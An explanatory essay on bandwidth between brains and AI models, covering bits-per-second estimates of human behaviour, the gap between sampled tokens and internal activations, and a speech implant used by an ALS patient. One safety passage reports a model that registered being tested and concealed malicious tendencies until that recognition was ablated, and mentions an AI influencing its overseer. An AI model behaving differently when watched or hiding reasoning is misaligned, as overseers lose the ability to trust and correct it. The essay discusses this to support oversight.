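# High-bandwidth, safe communication between human brains and AI models: brain implants and displays of model internals

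## What passes between a person and an AI model today

People and AI models communicate through text, speech and whatever a screen can show. A person types or speaks a request, and a language model (a program that learns to continue text, and the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) replies piece by piece. Far more happens inside the person's brain and the model than passes between them. The brain has billions of neurons, and the model computes long lists of numbers for every piece of a word it prints.

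Researchers are trying to widen this channel from both ends. On the human side, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) record brain activity to control a machine, stimulate the brain to deliver a signal, or do both. On the machine side, interpretability researchers study how AI models work internally and build tools that display what a model represents but leaves out of its output. Some companies and writers want to couple brains and AI systems so closely that the two act as one agent. All of these projects aim to increase bandwidth, but comparing a brain implant with a tool that displays a list of words requires a common unit.

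### Bits sent and bits received

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Picking one of eight equally likely options conveys 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options, are enough to identify it (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In general, a choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. In the game Twenty Questions, a guesser who routinely wins has singled out one item from about a million, which is 20 bits (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*).

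Predictable messages carry less information. Someone who has read "thank you very muc" learns almost nothing from the next letter. An alphabet of 26 letters could carry up to 4.7 bits per letter, but English averages only about 1 bit per character. An expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore transmits about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate roughly the same rate for human behaviour in general.

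The information rate of a channel is the number of bits per second that reach the receiver correctly. It can be a tiny fraction of the data a device records or transmits. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who communicates through 256 electrodes in his brain. The hardware samples each electrode 30,000 times a second, or nearly 7.7 million measurements a second in total. To decode speech, software condenses these to two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 numbers a second. The system produces text at an average of 56 words a minute.

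By the typist's conversion, 56 words a minute is a little under 5 bits per second. That figure doesn't deduct anything for wrong words from the decoder, the program that turns recorded brain activity into words, movements or images. Even if each raw measurement were only one bit, the recording would be more than a million times larger than the message. A manufacturer's electrode count or data rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a person can communicate.

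### Reading from a brain and writing to it

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up its spikes along with the local field potential, the summed activity of surrounding neurons. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats both signals as inputs for decoding. The two numbers per electrode in the ALS patient's system come from spikes. One is a count of how often the voltage crosses a threshold set at 4.5 times its usual fluctuation, and the other is the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur.

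Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery but give a much coarser signal than implanted ones. According to *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface*, electroencephalography (EEG) records the summed potentials of thousands of aligned cells near each electrode, so it cannot isolate the contribution of any single cell.

Implants also have a sampling problem. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) cites recordings of spikes from more than 100 micrometres away, but also a study in which neurons were distinguishable only within 30 micrometres. Recent probes typically resolve no more than about three neurons per electrode. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds some 92,000 neurons, so recording all of them at that yield would take over 30,000 electrodes. Human experiments so far have sampled hundreds of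 neurons out of billions. Electrode placement therefore matters a great deal. One of the four arrays in the ALS patient's speech cortex picked up little speech-related activity, though it proved useful for moving a cursor.

Engineers often call recording "reading" and stimulation "writing", as *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* does. Writing devices are already in medical use. Deep brain stimulation sends controlled pulses to target areas, mainly to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants give people with hearing loss a sense of sound. But the computer metaphor can mislead. *Interfacing with the Brain* objects that "write-in" implies a lasting change to the brain, whereas plain electrical stimulation ends when the current stops, and nobody can yet write a memory or a skill into a brain. A stimulating implant delivers a signal that the person still has to perceive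 and make sense of.

A single system can both read from the brain and stimulate it. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a robotic arm, developed by Flesher and colleagues, that paralysed people control through electrodes in the motor cortex while stimulation gives them artificial sensory feedback. Most BCIs for communication only read, and users get feedback by looking at a screen.

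### How a language model produces a word

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through many layers in sequence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* summarizes the steps. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. At the first layer, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer reads the vector and adds what it has computed, also drawing on earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

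An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. Examples include the number of characters in a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge, and desperation. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers project the activation onto the concept's direction. They scale the direction to length 1, multiply it by the activation number by number, and add up the products.

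In a simplified example with two numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation removes a component of an activation to see what the model can no longer do. Here that means subtracting 2.6 times the direction, which leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on the direction is zero. If a model can no longer answer questions about the Golden Gate Bridge after its "Golden Gate Bridge" direction is ablated, but handles other questions as before, that is good evidence that it was using the direction. A high projection alone would show only that the direction and the topic tend to occur together.

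The person receives only the sampled token, not these numbers. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), the final vector may represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which is right, and sampling a single token discards this information. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that some information survives inside the model, because intermediate activations stay in a cache that the model uses to compute later tokens. But only the layers above a given layer can use its cached results, and the top layer's output never enters the cache. Information from the top of the model can therefore get back to the bottom only through the sampled token.

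### Seventeen bits against 65,536

Comparing the bits in one token with the bits in one activation shows the size of that bottleneck. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same two figures for DeepSeek's newer V4-Flash, though that model also expands its residual stream fourfold. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or just under 17. One activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many as the token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller model, with 40,960 bits against about 15, a bandwidth gap of roughly 2,700 to one.

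This ratio is the simplest argument for looking inside a model, but it greatly overstates what there is to find because it compares a limit on information with an amount of storage. The numbers in an activation are partly redundant, and the model cannot use every decimal place. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) defines a vector's capacity as the number of effective coordinates times log₂ of the number of distinguishable values each can take. To use invented figures, if 1,000 coordinates varied independently and the model could distinguish four levels in each, the capacity would be 2,000 bits rather than 65,536. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence of such a limit. Its estimate of the information in a layer's activations rises as the preceding text gets longer, then levels off at a fixed value.

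Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much information a vector can hold. They froze a model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. It supplied about 4,870 bits of information, or about 7% of the vector's storage size. The limit was on information rather than length. With random words, which the model could not predict, the vector supplied a similar number of bits (about 4,540) but reproduced only 792 tokens.

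Even 4,870 bits is a generous estimate of a vector's content. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the earlier reconstructions failed once the model had to generate the text unaided, because the few remaining errors were in the first two tokens and threw off everything after them. Their stricter method, which accepts only perfect reproduction, still packed about 1,440 tokens into one vector on average. But adding a packed vector lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions even when the original text was still there to read, and when the model had to write its own answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. The vector steered the model into reciting a text but didn't supply content that the model could use for another purpose. Both experiments also used specially tuned input vectors, so they indicate what a vector can be made to carry but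 don't measure what an ordinary activation carries.

The 17 bits are also an upper limit. Ordinary prose is predictable, so a token usually carries less information than that. Dividing the information by the number of tokens in Tarasov and colleagues' experiment gives roughly 3 bits per token. Both figures in the comparison are therefore too high, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the true ratio.

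There is still good reason to think that activations hold useful information that the token omits. Wang and colleagues modified a transformer to feed its top-layer vector back in along with the sampled token. Models with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) then matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. The vector would be unlikely to help if it contained only the chosen word.

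A reader may not be able to use that extra information, because readers need more than the minimum number of bits. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) shows this for a language model reading stored notes. The 110 to 281 bits required on its benchmark would in theory fit into 7 to 17 tokens, but a plain format with one line per item used about twenty tokens for each item. A person reading a model's activations would presumably need at least as much redundancy, and reads far more slowly than a language model.

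### What "safe" has to cover

A high-bandwidth connection to the brain can harm the person who uses it. Brain surgery kills neurons, and Kaszás and colleagues measure the damage by the "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. For one implant in a human patient, they estimate 30,720 destroyed for 113 recorded, a ratio of about 272. Thinner probes, used briefly during operations, have ratios below 10. Rigid probes also provoke scarring over time, which degrades the signal. Patients with deep brain stimulators may have trouble with speech or balance. Mental privacy is also at risk. The ALS patient's speech decoder runs continuously in the background, so Card and colleagues gave him a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his data. Any device that reads more of the brain than the user means to send needs a clear rule about who controls such a mode.

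Safety also includes protecting the person's judgement. A false message can be as fluent as a true one. For example, a decoder can wrongly attribute a sentence to a patient, or a clear explanation of a model's "thoughts" can have little to do with what the model computed. A message may also be manipulative. A channel that carries more information, or carries it more directly, gives the recipient less opportunity to stop and check.

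People who supervise an AI model rely mostly on the text it produces, which can leave out important information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words a model is disposed to say. It reports cases in which a model internally registered that it was being tested, and in which ablating that recognition brought out malicious tendencies the model had otherwise concealed. Better tools for reading activations would help supervisors, while designs that let a model write out less of its reasoning make supervision harder. Closely coupling a brain to an AI system raises another problem, because the system might come to influence the person who is supposed to oversee it.

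Four questions follow for any channel between a person and an AI model, whether it consists of electrodes or of words on a screen:

- Which way does the information flow?
- How much of it do measurements show getting through?
- How does anyone know that the message is right?
- What can go wrong, for the person or for human control of the AI?

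## How fast people can take in and give out information

Zheng and Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated in the journal *Neuron* in 2024 that human senses gather about a billion bits per second, but human behaviour conveys only about 10. They concluded that a healthy person with a brain implant linked directly to a computer would communicate no faster than someone with a telephone. The estimate is more secure for some kinds of behaviour than for others, which affects what it means for implants.

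### Counting what a person might do next

The method measures how uncertain an observer is about what someone will do in the next second. The observer lists the possible actions, estimates the probability p of each, and computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it falls to 1.75 bits, because the observer can guess the action correctly more often. Dividing the entropy by the time taken gives a rate in bits per second.

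The measured rate depends on how finely the observer distinguishes one action from another. Measuring a scratching finger in thousandths of a millimetre yields far more "different" movements than measuring it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by giving the person a definite task, such as typing, where striking a different key counts as a different action. They treat variation that doesn't affect the task, such as striking the same key a millisecond later, as noise and subtract it.

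### Typists, cubers and card champions

The typist's rate is based on 1 bit per character, a convention that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of how well readers can predict the next letter of a text. Typists rely on the same predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a limit of 10 bits per second would allow only about two random letters a second, compared with ten letters of ordinary text.

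Zheng and Meister did similar sums for other activities, many of them from record books:

| Activity | Bits | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying English at 120 words a minute | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Following a talk at 160 words a minute | 800 | 60 | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a string of binary digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |
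| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 | 12.74 | 17.7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft at peak speed | 1,000 | 60 | 16.7 |

Blindfolded cube solving separates perception from movement. The contestant studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. He hardly needed his hands for this part, yet his rate was close to a typist's. Top cubers also divide their time about equally between looking and turning, which would be surprising if their fingers were much slower than their minds. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

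Having to hold the cube in memory may not explain why Cherry was slow. Card memorizers have to remember which of 52! (52 × 51 × 50 and so on) possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, a deck is in. They wait longer than Cherry did, starting to recall the deck five minutes after they first see it, but the record holder's rate was no lower. Memorizing could still be the slow step, since both contests require it.

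Laboratory experiments that need almost no memory give similar results. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick lit one of up to ten lamps and timed how long people took to press the matching key. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each extra bit added the same amount of time. A follow-up found a rate of about 5 bits per second. Paul Fitts then extended the idea to arm movements, scoring the difficulty of hitting a target of width W at distance D as log₂(2D/W) bits and dividing by the time taken. A 2-centimetre target 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits, so reaching it in 0.4 seconds gives 10 bits per second. His practised participants achieved 10 to 12 bits per second.

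### How far to trust the number

Some of Zheng and Meister's calculations are wrong. In the falling-block game Tetris, a T-shaped piece can land in 4 orientations and 9 positions, so each placement carries at most log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces a second, or 15.5 to 20.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give about 7, the result of multiplying 36 by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm. They also count naming one object out of 1,000 as 20 bits instead of 10. Their resulting rate of 40 bits per second, for recognizing objects in a half-second glimpse, holds only because most people in that experiment named two objects.

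The paper's estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister consider many of them reliable only to within a factor of two. That spread is trivial compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between senses and behaviour, but a fourfold difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether an implant is worth having.

The selection of tasks is a bigger weakness. Zheng and Meister reviewed existing results instead of running new experiments. Zheng says in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that she searched through a century of literature. Many of the results are world records that ordinary people could not match. All come from tasks with a countable set of outcomes, which excludes activities such as dancing. A task also cannot reveal more information than it requires people to produce, so someone copying a manuscript cannot show that they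 could have conveyed more.

### Why speech comes out at 39 bits per second

A 2019 study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second. This rate is the information in each syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second. Languages that are spoken faster tend to carry less information per syllable, so the rate is roughly the same across languages.

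The cross-language figure of 39 bits per second is about three times the figure for an English talk, mainly because the two estimates exclude different amounts of predictable content. Speaking speed cannot explain the gap, since at 1 bit per character, 39 bits per second would require 468 words a minute, far beyond ordinary speech. At 160 words a minute, 39 bits per second would mean about 3 bits per character, so the cross-language method evidently counts as new much that a listener could have guessed from context. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is lower. The two figures therefore don't conflict, but anyone comparing an implant with natural speech has to use the same convention for both, because a speech implant scored at 1 bit per character will look much worse next to 39 bits per second than next to 13.

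How fast people convey information in speech also depends on their skill in the language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared native and non-native speakers reading the same texts in English, French and Spanish. The non-native speakers conveyed information at a substantially lower rate because they produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for each text.

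### A billion bits from the eyes

The sensory side of the comparison starts with a single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use for daytime vision. Its voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about 1 millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, turns these numbers into 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second. One eye has 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. (Meister's mention of a "trillion" bits in Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* doesn't match the paper.)

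The optic nerve carries much less than this. It has about a million fibres, each of which can fire about 50 times a second under strong stimulation. At roughly 2 bits per spike, it can carry at most 100 million bits per second, so the retina must compress the signal at least tenfold.

These figures are capacities, which the eye reaches only when the light changes strongly and rapidly at every cone. Someone looking at a blank wall receives far less information. The ratio of a hundred million to one therefore compares what the hardware could carry with what a message actually carries, but no plausible correction would bring the two rates close together.

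Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Part of it arises because people do one demanding thing at a time. They follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would narrow the gap, but why people can't have them is a mystery. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

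### Would an implant be any faster?

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, considers fingers too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

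The prediction fits the results for cubers, whose hands were not what limited their speed. But every measurement behind it relied on someone's eyes, ears, hands or voice. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that such measurements cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Zheng and Meister's own figures for reading and object recognition range from 28 to 50 bits per second, so an implant two to four times as fast as typing would not be very surprising, but there is no evidence that one could be a thousand times as fast.

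Jiang doubts that large gains are possible, partly for evolutionary reasons. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that brains have to coordinate their timing with muscles, whose basic proteins have changed little. If so, the brain's speed is suited to the body, and bypassing the body would not make thought much faster. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't give a number for the limit.

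A device benchmark can far exceed the limit without showing that a person can make choices at that rate. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes brain implants, reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This benchmark measures how quickly and accurately a device decodes signals. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the brain states a decoder can tell apart, and the messages a person can select and confirm. Increasing the first two may do little to increase the third.

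Predictive software can raise a user's words per minute without raising the information rate. If a decoder assigns a word a 90% probability, the user's confirmation adds only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The user still finishes the sentence sooner, but more of it comes from the software's predictions, and the user has to check that it is what they meant.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepts the argument for conscious tasks but objects that it omits unconscious ones. He told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the signals for standing and walking. Including them could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply to Zheng and Meister in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

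Walking is a problem for Zheng and Meister even under their own rule, which counts variation in a movement as signal only if it affects the result. The rule excludes the exact timing of a keystroke because it doesn't change the typed page. But small corrections at the ankle should count, since they can prevent a fall. It is unclear how many bits they would add, because the paper has no measurement for walking.

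Its discussion of unconscious processing deals mainly with learning. In one example, kittens grow up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapt to lines within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180. Zheng and Meister estimate that the kittens learn log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. That has little bearing on how an animal keeps its balance, but their estimate for a tethered fly is more relevant. As its surroundings rotate, the fly's attempts to turn convey 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. Automatic control can evidently be slow too, although this experiment covered only one direction of turning.

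Paradromics has a commercial reason to dispute the case against implants, but it largely accepts the numbers in its reply. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts a ceiling of tens of bits per second and agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought. He also argues that the mind limits how much information the body conveys. Describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second, more than ten times what behaviour seems to convey. Posture could encode that much if every joint moved independently. Real joints don't, so the figure doesn't measure how much information the brain actually uses to control them.

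Angle defends high-capacity implants on other grounds, arguing that a decoder may need a detailed recording to extract even a short message from the brain. Similarly, a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read a licence plate, even though the plate number takes up only a few bytes. This is a sound argument for more electrodes, but not for expecting a message rate above the human ceiling.

His other argument is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which the player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed, blind player could compete by hearing "cat" and telling a robot "left", but would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Zheng and Meister recommend spoken descriptions for blind people and voice commands for most paralysed people, since neither requires surgery.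 Angle considers both useful, but says people also want to see and to control their own movements. The disagreement is about what implants are for, so measuring bits per second can't settle it.

### Which limits a device could move

The debate runs together three limits: how fast people make deliberate choices, how much data their senses collect, and how fast they understand it.

A new device can help most with deliberate choices when injury or poor equipment keeps someone below the normal rate. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, depending on the task, but only 0.3 to 0.5 with the BCI. Better hardware and decoding could close that gap, and they have already brought speech implants to around 5 bits per second. It is less clear that a device could raise the normal rate, because an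 implant that replaces the hands doesn't obviously change cognitive control, the process of selecting and prioritizing information. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated from people's accuracy that cognitive control can handle only 3 to 4 bits per second.

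Devices can increase the data that reaches the brain when an eye or ear no longer works. For someone with healthy senses, a device would add to sensory data that the brain already discards almost entirely. The extra data might enrich experience, as Angle hopes, but there is little reason to think it would speed up decisions.

Understanding is harder to measure. Readers take in 7 to 9 letters each time their eyes pause, which lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, so Zheng and Meister estimate that they take in 28 to 45 bits per second. This ignores time spent moving the eyes and rereading. Speed readers cover about 60 characters a second, but they understand less. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for how people work with AI agents, estimates that people can tell an agent at most about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech. It puts the limit from agent to person much higher, because a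 good diagram can convey orders of magnitude more per second than prose. But it notes that the visual limit is poorly characterized, and a diagram may display far more than a viewer understands.

The format of a message probably matters as much as its size. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes that minimize the information shared between the earlier and later parts of a message. These codes broke messages into parts resembling words and phrases, and real languages also share less of this information than artificial baselines do. Language may therefore suit a mind that can carry only a little information forward at a time. An unfamiliar code sent straight to the brain would lack this advantage at first, and the user would have to learn it.

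An implant also cannot simply install the knowledge needed to make sense of a signal. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would fail because the pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, senses and past practice. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Two parties who share enough background can accomplish a lot even over a slow channel. For example, "the usual place at eight" carries very few bits, but it tells a friend where to go and when.

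## Reading attempted speech: Casey Harrell's implant

Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, thinks clearly but has lost most of the muscle control that speech requires. Before his implant, people familiar with his voice could understand about seven words a minute, and he typed about six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. In July 2023, surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Card and colleagues described this 256-electrode system in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

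Over nearly two years, Harrell used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He communicated 183,060 sentences (1,960,163 words) at an average of 56.1 words a minute, about eight times his previous rate. He also kept a full-time job. For the first nine months, a researcher had to be present. After that, the trial's rules allowed his carers to connect the equipment themselves, which takes about 20 minutes. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days.

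### From brain activity to a sentence

Harrell has to try to speak because the decoder relies on the brain activity that accompanies the attempt. Decoding speech that a person only imagines is harder. At first Harrell made sounds as he tried. Later he switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less and raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

The software smooths the two numbers it computes for each electrode every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest numbers to estimate the probability that Harrell is attempting each phoneme, one of the units of sound, such as "sh", that make up words. For about the first 600 days this was a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of earlier input from one step to the next. The team then switched to a transformer. According to the *Peer Review File* that the journal published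 with the paper, the error rate for prompted sentences fell from 2.5% of words with the recurrent network to below 1% with the transformer.

To train the network, the researchers had Harrell try to say sentences shown on a screen. They knew which phonemes each sentence contained but not when he attempted each one. They therefore used a training method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways the phonemes could be spread over the recording and adjusts the network to increase the total.

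An n-gram language model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, then turns phoneme probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Provisional words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second after he attempts them. When he finishes, the software processes the whole utterance again, lists the 100 most likely word sequences and uses a large language model to rescore them. Since day 361 after the operation, the large language model has also received his recent sentences as context. With the transformer, the software takes a median of 1.2 seconds to finish a sentence of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds to finish a longer one.

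The system can speak the result in a digital version of Harrell's voice, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes. He can also correct the text, usually with an eye tracker that selects the on-screen button he is looking at. At first he could only choose among the five most likely sentences. Later versions let him replace, insert or delete single words, and use an on-screen keyboard to type things the decoder handles badly, such as web addresses. He then rates the sentence. Those he marks as correct become training data, which helps the decoder keep up with gradual changes in his brain signals.

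### Likely words and intended words

The decoder combines how well each word fits the brain activity with how likely the word is in context. It tends to confuse sounds that people articulate in similar ways, such as "p" and "b". In an invented example, the phoneme evidence after "I have to pay the" favours "pill" over "bill" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language model gives "bill" a probability of 0.2 and "pill" only 0.001. The products are 0.08 for "bill" and 0.0006 for "pill", so the decoder chooses "bill". Usually this corrects a mistake, but if Harrell meant "pill", perhaps in a joke about the price of medicine, the software has replaced his word with a more ordinary one.

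Without a language model, the output would be hard to read. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) decoded a public set of Harrell's recordings without one, and at best 23.8% of the characters were wrong. The network and the sentences differ from those in Card and colleagues' tests, so the language model doesn't account for the whole difference in accuracy. Most of the language model's contribution seems to come before the final rescoring. In *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), which used one participant's recordings, rescoring with a large language model lowered the word error rate only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

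How much weight a decoder should give its language model depends on the quality of the recording. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Thirteen trained musicians listened to two poems or imagined them. Decoding worked best with an intermediate weight, but the best weight was higher for imagined speech, where the brain signal was weaker. A decoder tuned only for accuracy will therefore rely more on the language model's predictions when the recording contains less evidence of what the user meant.

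In the extreme case, the brain contributes nothing to the text. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which several programs that turn EEG recordings into text scored at least as well when given random noise instead. That can't explain Harrell's results, because in the prompted tests the decoder received only his brain activity, and no language model could guess 99% of the words in unfamiliar sentences. The risk for him is limited to individual words and phrases, but those can matter a great deal. According to the survey, language models can alter a user's wording, and decoders that aim only for the gist can lose a name or a negation.

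Harrell's experience suggests that unusual wording causes errors. He told Card and colleagues that the decoder does much worse with sentences of about three words or fewer, which give it little context. He also thinks that most of the sentences it gets completely wrong come from his "obsession" with finding exactly the right word. The correction screen also offers replacements that suit the context, which makes an ordinary word easier to choose than a surprising one.

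The system has also produced text when Harrell probably wasn't trying to say anything. When he fell asleep with the decoder running, it sometimes detected speech and displayed nonsense. The researchers counted 3,714 "sentences" from periods when the eye tracker had lost his gaze for at least two minutes, which suggested he was tired or asleep. They compared these with 139,364 from periods when he was alert. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations of speech implants should cover uncertainty and safeguards against unintended decoding as well as accuracy.

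Card and colleagues' analysis of alertness includes a measure that might help with both. It counts the changes needed to turn the network's phonemes into those of the final sentence. A high count means the language model overrode much of what the network decoded. The researchers used the count to study how tiredness affects accuracy, but displaying it could also warn Harrell, or the person he is talking to, that a sentence is largely guesswork.

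### How often the sentences were right

In everyday use only Harrell knew what he had meant to say, so he rated the sentences himself. The researchers told him to be strict, so a sentence that showed "cat" when he meant "cats" was not correct. By his ratings, 53.3% of sentences were correct immediately, another 12.9% were correct after he fixed them, and 26.1% were mostly correct. Together these make up the 92% that the paper reports as at least mostly correct. In the sentences he fixed, he changed about one word in eight.

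Harrell rates a sentence "mostly correct" when at least two-thirds of its words are right, although he says that longer sentences with this rating usually have 85% to 95% of their words right. One example, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is grammatical, so a listener couldn't tell which part was wrong. Another, "very decision because you will see so many jokes", is visibly garbled. Fluent errors like the first are more dangerous because only Harrell can catch them.

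The accuracy of over 99% comes from prompted tests in which Harrell vocalized, at an average of 30.6 words a minute. When he spoke silently, as he prefers to in daily life, accuracy was 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute. The paper's best accuracy and its average speed of 56.1 words a minute therefore come from different conditions. Card and colleagues acknowledge that decoding was less consistent in free conversation than in prompted tests.

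One peer reviewer asked whether anyone had checked Harrell's ratings. Card and colleagues answered that they had no objective way to do this, since they couldn't reasonably ask him what he had meant by every flawed sentence. Harrell estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time. He also had reason to be careful, because marking bad sentences as correct would make his decoder worse. Early in the trial, researchers went through all 43 sentences of one session with him and found 2.5% of the words wrong. Similar periodic checks during later home use would have made the ratings much easier to trust.

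Another reviewer objected to the bulk of the equipment, which fills a wheeled rack with computers and plugs into connectors that pass through Harrell's skin. Card and colleagues added to the paper's list of limitations that he can't use the system away from home. The same reviewer pointed out that people with late-stage ALS often lose the eye control that Harrell uses to correct and rate sentences. The researchers replied that he can also operate the whole interface with a cursor he controls with his brain. In a test, he selected small targets faster with this cursor than with his eyes (2.9 versus 0.8 bits per second), but he selected large targets faster with his eyes. A third reviewer considered the study an important practical advance but not a major scientific one. All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper.

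### Speed and accuracy since 2023

Harrell's 56.1 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits per second by the typist's conversion, before any deduction for errors. Counting only the 66% of sentences that ended up exactly right, and assuming they were of average length, gives about 3.1 bits per second. This undercounts, because a sentence with one wrong word can still convey most of its meaning, so the true figure is probably between the two. A talk in English conveys about 13 bits per second by the same conversion.

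Harrell's system is slower than two that researchers reported in 2023, but far more accurate:

| System | Words a minute | Bits per second before errors | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
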